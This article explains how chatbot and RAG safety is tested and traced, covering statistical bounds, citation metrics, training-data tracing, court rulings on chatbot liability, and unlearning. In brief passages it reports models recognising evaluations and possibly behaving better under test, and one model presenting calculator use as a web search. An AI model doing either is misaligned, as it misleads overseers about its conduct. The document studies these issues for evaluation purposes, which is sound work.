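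Even these figures are valid only if every trial is independent. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction, which Kaur describes as approximate, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ measures how similar their results are. If 3,000 questions come from 120 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

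In the earlier sampling example, about 3 heart patients in 100 got a dangerous reply. A tester who asks the question once has a 97% chance of missing the dangerous reply, and would need to ask about 100 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeated tries can also help a developer predict failures that are too rare to see. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each test question, even when no harmful reply had appeared. They found that if q is the probability of a harmful reply to the worst question in a set, −ln q shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger.

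As an invented example, let q be the probability that a question draws a harmful reply, and suppose −ln q is 10 for the worst of 100 questions and 7 for the worst of 1,000. Those values correspond to probabilities of 0.005% and 0.09%, so a test with one reply per question would almost certainly find no harmful replies. If each further tenfold increase in questions also multiplies −ln q by 0.7, it falls to 4.9 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 3.43 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.7% and 3%. Somebody who repeatedly asked the worst of the 100,000 questions would soon get a harmful reply.

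When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A developer can use forecasts this accurate as a warning, but not to certify that a system is safe. The method also depends on the test questions resembling those users will ask.

### Test questions and real use

The prompts used to test a system often don't resemble what real users write. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The test prompts had a text similarity score of 0.19 against one another but only 0.055 against the real questions. The real questions came mostly from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble requests from people who want to cause harm. But they are a poor substitute for messages from patients who mention their pills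 in passing.

Models can recognize many tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but labeled real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. A model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than it does with users.

OpenAI checks a new model before release by replaying real conversations. Software removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and the new model writes a replacement. GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a category of prohibited content changed by at least half. Replaying predicted the direction of the change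 in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Replaying was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. The worst error involved a model that used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Replaying predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2 after release. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

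OpenAI notes that outside auditors usually can't use private conversations. When the company repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. A charity launching its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay, so it needs a pilot with real users.

### Testing a RAG system in parts

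A RAG system needs more tests because it can fail in more places, and each failure needs a different repair. If the heart patient asks about restarting the pills and gets a dangerous answer, the hospital's leaflet may be out of date, the search may have returned the dose without the warning, or the model may have misread a correct passage.

Reviewers can read the corpus for errors, outdated advice and private information. But this can't show that the system is safe, since An and colleagues found that most unsafe replies followed safe passages.

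Developers test the retriever by writing questions for which they know the right passages and measuring how often the search finds them. They test the model by giving it the right passage and comparing its reply with the text. They should also give it passages that don't contain the answer, to see whether it answers anyway. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which a customer asks whether a business plan includes a certain feature. The retrieved page doesn't mention the feature, but the model says yes, based on what it learned in training.

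Good results for each part don't guarantee a good system. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time, the two together succeed only about 90% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that improving one part can harm another, for example when a search returns extra passages that make the reply worse.

A model can be less safe as part of a larger system than it is by itself. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the safest model gave harmful replies to 1.9% of the requests in one test set when used by itself, and to 11.2% when it worked as a search agent. Only a test of the whole system would have found this increase. Such a test doesn't show which part failed, so developers also need to test the parts separately.

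### When the corpus is the live web

With live search, the corpus keeps changing after the test. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares results for the same queries run about two months apart. For Google's AI Overviews, only 18% of the links found in either run appeared in both, compared with 45% for ordinary search. If each run returned ten links, an 18% overlap would mean that about three were the same.

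New sources don't necessarily change the answer, and the Overviews covered much the same topics in both runs. But an auditor who approved the sources in July would have to read mostly new ones in September.

A generative search system can retrieve different sources even when an auditor repeats a question immediately. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, especially from smaller communities. It recommends repeating each query and measuring how much the sources vary. Testing only popular subjects would make such a system look more stable than it is.

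Some of the new pages will be unreliable. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* that 4.3% of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often toward accepting risky or unproven treatments.

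A developer can save the search results from a test and replay them, which shows whether a change to the model made its replies better or worse. But the saved results gradually stop resembling what users' searches return, so the developer also has to keep testing with live results after release.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat avoids much of this problem because it answers only from guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service built it and tested it in two public pilots before launching it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Its corpus is closed but large. At five minutes a page, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read the site's 80,000 pages of guidance.

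The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes tests of the chatbot's components and of the whole system. The team measured retrieval and the sorting of user questions separately. Experts and language models judged whether answers were accurate, complete and faithful to the retrieved guidance, among other criteria. Specialists also tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A public code repository, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, contains tools that run one component at a time and compare its output with the expected result.

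The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives results from two pilots of the chatbot. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed answers to the 1,338 that were within the chatbot's scope.

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many that failed covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, it answered about 79% of in-scope questions accurately.

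These figures measure the quality of answers, not how often they cause harm. An answer that leaves out a minor detail and one that makes somebody miss a benefits deadline both count as inaccurate, and the post doesn't report how common the serious mistakes were.

The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the safeguards stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.6%, but only for the kinds of tricks these users tried.

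The Government Digital Service designed the system so that it can switch to newer models, and each switch could change the results. The service therefore monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for people to review. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes a government tool with much weaker checks. The Home Office uses the tool to summarize asylum cases, and spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot did. Between April and July, the department's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries.

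## Tracing a reply to its source

Testing never catches every harmful reply, so somebody will eventually have to find out which text a harmful reply's words came from, whether that text supports them, and who is legally responsible for them. The first two answers may not determine the third. Google's advice to put glue in pizza sauce matched a Reddit joke that fully supported it, but Google presented the joke as a cooking tip.

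### Stored replies

A developer can use a retrieve-and-rank system's log to find the entry behind each reply, such as the "Good for you, keep it up!" that the heart patient received. If they have also kept that version of the ranker and the pool, they can enter the same message again and get the same reply.

This record shows where the system found the sentence, but not who wrote it or why. The author may have been congratulating a friend who had taken up running. Thousands of people have probably typed the same words, and a developer who removes duplicates keeps only one copy. In a pool like XiaoIce's, a neural generator may even have produced the sentence.

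Developers can preserve some of a reply's context by storing it with its date, its web address and the message it originally answered. The Alexa user who heard a Reddit post about killing foster parents had none of that context. But these details can also expose the people who wrote the replies, so a developer working with private messages like Iruda's would have to store the details where the chatbot can't access them, or not collect them.

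Even a perfect trace may lead to an entry that is harmless on its own, so an investigator needs the conversation and the scores as much as the entry.

### Measuring citations

The log of a RAG system can list the passages that the model received, but a reply may draw on any of them, or on none. Many systems therefore add citations, which link each sentence to one or more pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how good these links are:

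- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

Suppose the heart patient asks, "Can I just start again?" and gets a reply of four sentences with four citations.

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages support |
|---|---|---|
| "If you have missed more than two days, ask your doctor before restarting." | Page 1 | The whole sentence |
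| "Restarting at the full dose can cause dizziness and fainting." | Pages 2 and 3 | Page 2 mentions only dizziness, page 3 only fainting |
| "You can take an extra tablet to catch up." | Page 4 | Nothing, because the page is about another drug |
| "Most people feel normal again within a day." | None | Nothing |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Pages 2 and 3 each support only half of their sentence, but they count toward precision because together they cover all of it. Page 4 doesn't count, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

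Citing every page it finds might raise a system's recall, but most of the extra citations would be irrelevant and would lower precision. The rule for partial support can also lower precision when a reply gives the patient a better source. If the second sentence cited a fifth page that mentioned both dizziness and fainting, pages 2 and 3 would stop counting, since one page now supports the whole sentence. Precision would fall to 2/5, or 40%.

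Both measures give every sentence the same weight. The advice to take an extra tablet is the most dangerous sentence in the reply, but it lowers recall no more than the harmless remark about feeling normal. Neither measure depends on whether the cited pages are true, so a reply that recommends glue and cites the joke scores 100% on both.

Liu, Zhang and Liang used these measures in early 2023 to test Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, with 1,450 questions for each. Human annotators judged the answers. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%, close to the figures for the invented reply above. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. With only four systems, this pattern may reflect differences between particular products, but it is a reason not to judge a system's citations by how much users like its answers.

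These products have changed greatly since then, but unsupported claims have not gone away, as the HalluHard results for 2026 models showed.

### Medical and news answers

SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether the sources cited in chatbots' medical answers supported the claims in those answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that SourceCheckup found answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

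The article adds that a source can be real and support the claim but still be inadequate for the person asking. Tessa's diet advice, for example, would have been unsuitable for people with eating disorders even with a reputable source for every number. Citation recall and precision can't detect this because they compare the reply only with the cited source.

News assistants have similar problems with sources. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the answers.

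AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. In 31%, there were serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing.

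The 31% is a share of whole answers, so it can't be compared with the share of bad citations that Liu, Zhang and Liang found. A long answer with nine good citations and one seriously misleading one could count as a failure. The results were somewhat better than those of an earlier BBC study, and the assistants have changed again since 2025.

A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists several kinds of sourcing error, including invented links and incorrect attribution of syndicated content, which is content that one outlet republishes from another. If an assistant credits a newspaper with a news agency's report, the link works and the page supports the claim, but a person trying to correct the report may contact the wrong organization.

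### Agreement and use

A cited page can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model learned the answer in training, so it writes "Berlin" and then cites a page containing that word. They call this post-rationalization. The citation may be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the page.

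Some systems are designed to look for supporting pages after the model has written its answer. Agnoli and colleagues raised the possibility that Google's AI Overviews does this too.

Whether the model used the page matters a great deal to a developer trying to fix a harmful reply, though it may not matter to a reader who only wants to check a fact. If the model took a dangerous dose from a leaflet, correcting the leaflet should help. But if the dose came from the model's own knowledge and the system added the leaflet afterwards, the model may keep recommending that dose after the leaflet is corrected.

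A developer can test whether the model used a document by removing it and asking again, keeping the conversation, the other passages, the model and its settings the same. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the developer should ask many times. Suppose the advice about missing two days appears in 19 of 20 replies when the hospital's page is in the prompt, but in only 6 of 20 without it. The page raised the rate from 30% to 95%, so the model was clearly using it. If those rates are exact, at least two-thirds of the replies that gave the advice with the page in the prompt depended on it, but the test can't show whether a particular reply did.

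The test is less informative if the advice appears just as often without the page. The page may have had no effect on the reply, or the model may have used it when it was available and relied on training or another passage when it was not. Wallat and colleagues similarly point out that a model that used a document could still reach the same answer another way after the document changes.

Changing the document can reveal more than removing it. If the developer edits the page to read "four days" and the replies change to four days, the model is using the page. The developer has to do this in a private copy so that real patients don't see the altered advice.

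### What planted words reveal

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text instead of removing it. They gave Command R+, a model built for RAG, questions from Google users along with five passages from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin," added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase added no useful information to that passage, so it gave no good reason to cite it.

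The results include only the new answers that repeated the original phrase. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model had not cited before and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

One of these high rates is hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it cited each passage before they added anything. On one set of questions, they looked at passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model had cited the unaltered passage in all 69 cases and cited the altered version somewhere in the reply in 58 of them, so the 84% can't be read as a failure rate. The 55% figure for Command R+ may have the same flaw if it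 includes citations anywhere in the answer.

The result for relevant but uncited passages is more reliable. Qwen's citations moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

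Khan and Bhuyan call such citations unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the model got its answer. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words instead of evidence. The answer still may not have come from training, because the model could have read the article about Ledger and labeled its answer with the wrong number. Either way, an investigator who relied on the citation would open the wrong document.

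Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct answers. The training didn't clearly improve any agent's citations, and one agent's were slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every agent the same passages instead of letting it search, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out part of how the agents normally work.

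### Exact quotations

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by having the model quote its sources exactly. The model puts the words in quotation marks and identifies the document. Ordinary software then searches the document for the same string, so no safety judge or other model has to decide whether the words match. If the string isn't there, the software rejects the reply or removes the quotation.

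Web pages differ in spacing, line breaks and styles of quotation mark, so the software should ignore those differences, or it will reject accurate quotations. It should not ignore missing words. It also needs a minimum quotation length, because a two-word quotation could match almost any page on the subject.

A successful match guarantees only that the quoted words appear in that version of that document. The words may still be false, the quotation unfair, or the rest of the reply inaccurate. Suppose a hospital's page reads, "Do not start again at your usual dose without asking your doctor." A model could write that the hospital tells patients to "start again at your usual dose." The quotation would match the page exactly, but the advice would be the opposite of what the hospital meant.

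Requiring whole sentences would prevent this mistake, but a whole sentence can mislead too. "Missing a few tablets is rarely dangerous" might come just before "Heart medication is an exception." The page might also quote a common myth to correct it. Showing the surrounding paragraph next to the quotation lets the user notice these problems, but only if they read it. In spoken conversation, few people would listen to a whole paragraph.

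Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that systems which copied or closely paraphrased pages had more accurate citations because a page usually supports text taken from it. But the copied sentences were sometimes irrelevant to the question, which made the answers less helpful.

### Estimating influence

When a purely generative system produces a harmful reply, the developer has no entry or passage to look up. They have to search the training data, which may contain billions of documents.

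The most direct way to find out whether a document caused a reply would be to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do this for every document, so researchers estimate the result instead. Training on a document moves each of the model's parameters slightly up or down. Let u be the vector of these movements, and let v be a vector showing how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the logarithm of the reply's probability. A simple estimate of the document's influence is the dot product of the two:

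change in ln P(reply) ≈ u · v

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a document moves them by (0.02, 0.01), and v is (3, −1). The estimate is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, which means that the document made the reply about 5% more likely. A harmful reply with a probability of 3% would have had a probability of about 2.85% without the document, so the document contributed to the reply but was far from its only cause. A standard method called influence functions starts from the same idea and also accounts for how the rest of the training data would have affected the parameters.

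The calculation is enormous for a real model. OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on 3.2 billion documents. Comparing one reply with every document in this way would mean computing a vector of 32 billion numbers for each document, then doing about 10²⁰ multiplications. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes influence functions as impractical with trillions of tokens of training data.

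Influence estimates are easier to test on a smaller scale. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test called fact tracing, in which researchers train an existing model further on a set of short abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only after this training. They then check whether a tracing method can find the abstracts that contain each fact. The test is useful, but it counts an abstract as the right answer if it states the fact, even though nobody has shown that the abstract caused the model's reply. The model may have learned more from an abstract with different wording.

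### Matching text against training data

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for exact matches to parts of a reply. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of 458 tokens.

The developers sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can find any string without reading all 4.6 trillion tokens. It looks for the longest strings that the reply shares with the training data and, for a reply of that length, keeps about 23 made up of many or unusual words. For each string, it retrieves up to 10 documents and puts those most relevant to the conversation first. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 out of 3 on average.

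Matching a reply to text in the training data can help an investigator who knows what to look for. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data. A user could then open the original web page and judge whether it was reliable. The method requires the full training data, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial assistants.

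Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the reply or as evidence for it. A sentence may appear on hundreds of pages, and the tool can't show which of them mattered. The model might also have written the same sentence without any of those pages, because it had learned each part elsewhere. A long memorized passage is much stronger evidence of copying, but even then there may be many copies online.

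The tool can also miss the real source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which often contained none of the new names. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and the tool scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. A reworded harmful claim would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

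This method works even less well for context-dependent harm. If a generative system tells the heart patient "Good for you, keep it up!", a search of the training data might find thousands of copies of that sentence in conversations about exercise, homework and new jobs. None of them would explain why the model used it here. An influence estimate might find conversations in which people praised each other for giving something up, but removing them all could also stop the model from congratulating somebody who has quit smoking.

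### The chatbot and the airline

The company that runs a chatbot may be responsible for a reply even if nobody can explain how the chatbot produced it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight after their grandmother died. A chatbot there told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the deadline, but could not get the refund.

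The chatbot's answer linked to a page called "Bereavement travel," which contradicted the answer. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the page stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after a trip. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page, and that the company was not liable for information from its chatbot.

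The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

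Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the answer could have been an outdated stored reply or newly generated text. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to both, since it depended on whose website it was and how much care the company had taken.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In Moffatt's case, the chatbot and the linked page belonged to the same company, but search engines mostly show pages written by other people. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, which had also decided GEMA's case against OpenAI, ruled on Google's summaries of such pages (LG München I, 2026).

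Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews that appeared in January 2026. When somebody searched for the name of their online shop plus the German word for "scam," Google answered "Yes" and described dishonest business practices, including subscription traps. It also connected the publishers with other companies. The publishers denied any such connection in a sworn statement to the court, and Google offered no real evidence of one.

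The court compared the summary with its sources and found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about somebody else, didn't mention the publishers. Google pointed to negative customer reviews, but the court found no reliable evidence in them of subscription traps or the alleged connection. The summary had apparently combined information about different businesses, much like the model in the earlier example that mixed up two drug leaflets.

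Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could follow the links to check it. The court disagreed. It considered the summary Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that being able to check a statement doesn't free anyone from liability for it, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate.

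The court also considered what would happen if Google were not responsible. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, so nobody would be held responsible for those claims unless the violation was obvious.

The ruling is an interim injunction and does not award damages. It orders Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, and Google could be fined up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The court suggested that a duty to check a summary might begin only after somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained in February. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

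### Quoted and newly written text

German law gives search engines more protection when they show links and short extracts from other people's pages. Under a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine generally has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. That court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that a search company can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can find pages without a summary and Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used.

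Copying text is not always legally safer than generating it. It also matters whether a reasonable user would think the company had adopted the content as its own. A visible link makes it clear that a search result is somebody else's text, but a listener has much less reason to think so when a socialbot reads out a stranger's post in Alexa's voice without naming the source. The protection for search engines might therefore not cover a retrieve-and-rank chatbot, even if it copies text word for word.

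Exact copying can also be the violation itself, as with the song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI, where even a perfect citation would not have solved the problem.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions about generated text under different laws. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt and Hamm based on competition law, and one from Hamburg that applied personality rights to a chatbot's false statement. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter for all of Germany.

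American courts are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements produced by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court has not found Google liable.

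## Blocking and removing harmful text

The Munich court could order Google to stop making false claims, but such an order leaves the company to work out how. The options depend on where the words come from. Suppose a chatbot tells heart patients, "You can take an extra tablet to catch up," which is dangerous with their medication. The developer might delete the sentence, keep the model from seeing it, retrain the model or block the finished reply. These remedies take anywhere from minutes to months, and none of them stops every harmful reply.

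### Deleting a stored reply

If the sentence comes from a response pool, the developer deletes the entry and its vector. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and the system can't use that entry again.

The pool may still contain copies of the deleted reply with different punctuation, which a text search will find, but the search will miss paraphrases such as "Just double up tomorrow." To find those, the developer can compare the deleted reply's vector with all the others and list the closest matches. The safe reply "Never take an extra tablet to catch up" may also be high on the list because it has nearly the same words as the deleted one, so somebody has to read the matches before deleting them. Reading 200 matches at 20 seconds each would take just over an hour.

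A deleted sentence can also come back if the pool grows with use, as it did in Cleverbot and XiaoIce, so the developer has to keep a list of deleted sentences and check new entries against it. The developer cannot delete copies that have already left the system, such as any downloads of the private messages that Iruda's developer published.

### Removing a document

In a RAG system, harmful advice may come from an outdated leaflet. If the search uses a separate index of passages, the developer has to delete the leaflet's passages from that index as well as the leaflet from the company's files.

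Some systems also save answers to common questions to avoid running the model again. A saved answer will still recommend the extra tablet after the leaflet is gone. If the developer recorded which passages each answer used, software can find and delete the affected answers immediately. Otherwise, the developer has to clear all the saved answers, which makes the system slower and more expensive until it has built up new ones. A patient who got the advice earlier in a conversation may also get it again, because the model's previous replies are part of its input.

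Deleting a document does not change what the model learned in training. Suppose the advice appears in 40% of replies when the leaflet is in the prompt and in 3% when it isn't. Deleting the leaflet prevents more than nine in ten of the bad replies, but if 10,000 patients ask the question, about 300 will still get the advice. Replacing the leaflet with one that warns against extra tablets would probably work better than deleting it and leaving the model to rely on its training.

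A developer who can't change the corpus can check the passages after each search and drop the harmful ones before the model receives them. This takes effect immediately, but it adds a check to every question and doesn't change what the model learned in training. Filtering did little to make the search agent that Zhan and colleagues tested safer.

With live search, the operator doesn't control the pages and can only exclude them from the results. Excluding a single page keeps the rest of the site available, but the same text may still appear at another address or on a site that copied it. Excluding the whole site also covers pages it publishes later, but removes its accurate pages too, and a health forum with one dangerous post about tablets may have thousands of useful ones. Lists of bad sites also miss harmful text on reputable sites, as the SWARM test showed, and few operators would exclude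 a reputable site.

### Keeping risky text outside the model

Text is easy to delete from a database but hard to remove from a trained model, so some researchers have tried to keep risky text out of the model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models only on text with low legal risk, such as old books and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a separate datastore that the model retrieves from while it generates text. Anyone who wants their text removed can have it deleted from the datastore without retraining the model.

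In the more successful of two versions, the datastore affects each token directly. It holds a vector for the text before every token, along with the token itself. As the model writes, the system finds the stored vectors most similar to the current text and works out which tokens tended to come next. It then mixes this estimate with the model's own:

P(token) = λ × P(token from the model) + (1 − λ) × P(token from the datastore)

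The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the reply so far is "You can take an" and λ is 0.5. The model gives "extra" a probability of 4%, and the datastore, which contains the outdated leaflet, gives it 60%, so the combined probability is 32%. After the developer deletes the leaflet, the system uses the next most similar texts. The model's own probability stays at 4%, so if these texts give "extra" a probability of 6%, the combined probability falls to 5%.

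Min and colleagues tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. Averaged across the novels, perplexity was 12.9 when the datastore contained the other six, 16.5 when it contained none of them, and 17.4 with no datastore. Deletion removed about 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest presumably came from other books. The test measured how well the system predicted a novel that was never in the datastore, and did not check whether the system could still produce a particular sentence from a deleted novel, for example because a review had quoted it.

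The datastore slows the system considerably, and enlarging it improves predictions but slows the system further. The design also sorts text by legal risk, not by harm. Min and colleagues warn that the many old books in the training data may make the model more toxic toward marginalized groups. Because those books are in the public domain, they were used to train the model and can't simply be deleted from it.

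*Co-LMLM*, a 2026 paper on a related design, objects that this kind of memory can't be directly inspected or edited. The claim about editing is too strong, since Min and colleagues deleted whole novels from such a memory, but a store of up to a billion vectors is certainly harder to read than a folder of leaflets.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a separate module for each of seven datasets, including news, Reddit posts and computer code, and combined them with a module trained on public web text. An operator can switch off a module at any time. Without the news module, the system became worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed. Switching off the Reddit module would quickly remove everything the system learned from Reddit, but it couldn't remove just one piece of advice about tablets. It also wouldn't remove the advice if it was in the public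 web text.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks up facts in a database instead of memorizing them. Deleting entries made the system forget those facts without harming its general abilities. The main drawback is that the developer must first label the facts in the training text and train a model specially.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether this design still produces facts after they are deleted. In 12,228 trials, they deleted a fact, including any entries that stated it under another name, then asked about it with the database on and off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With it on, the rate was 0.7% for the original database and 13.6% for databases with similar entries added. For instance, if the developer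 deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of government can still lead the system to Washington, D.C.

The 13.6% is worse than it looks, because the system answered only about 33% of the questions about those databases correctly before the deletions. Afterwards, it still gave about two-fifths as many correct answers as before. A developer who deletes an entry on missed tablets could have the same problem if an entry on forgotten pills remains.

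### Refusals and unlearning

If the advice comes from an ordinary model's training, there is no entry to delete. The developer can add refusal training by collecting questions about missed tablets, pairing them with safe replies and training the model on them. This takes much longer than deleting a leaflet, since the developer also has to test the new model. The dangerous reply becomes rarer but remains possible, as the formula for preference training shows.

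Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the text. Retraining from scratch without the text would achieve this, but it is far too expensive to do after every complaint. Most methods adjust the trained model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's parameters to make the text less probable rather than more.

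Text removed in this way can return when the developer trains the model on something else, perhaps to update it or teach it a new skill. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After further training on general descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage.

Yoon and colleagues tested how harmless training can bring back information a model has unlearned. Using questions about 200 invented authors, they made a model forget 10 of these authors and then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model had unlearned. The second set was much better at bringing back the forgotten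 names. When the unlearning used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the names, while the second recovered some after a few training updates.

This seems to have happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrase before the name, "The full name of the author is," rather than the name itself. Training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. If so, a developer who had removed the tablet advice might bring it back by training the model on harmless sentences such as "You can take an earlier bus to get there."

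Paraphrasing the questions before unlearning helped. After 50 steps with varied wording, the names did not return. The model also retained more about the authors it was supposed to remember. Its answers about them had a word overlap of 0.41 with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after ordinary gradient ascent. Refusal-style training was even easier to undo than unlearning because it only hid the answers.

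A developer may not notice that unlearning has failed. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data that unlearning was meant to remove. Judging by the models' output, unlearning often seemed to have worked. Internally, however, many of the unlearned models differed from the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from one another, and further training could recover some of the information.

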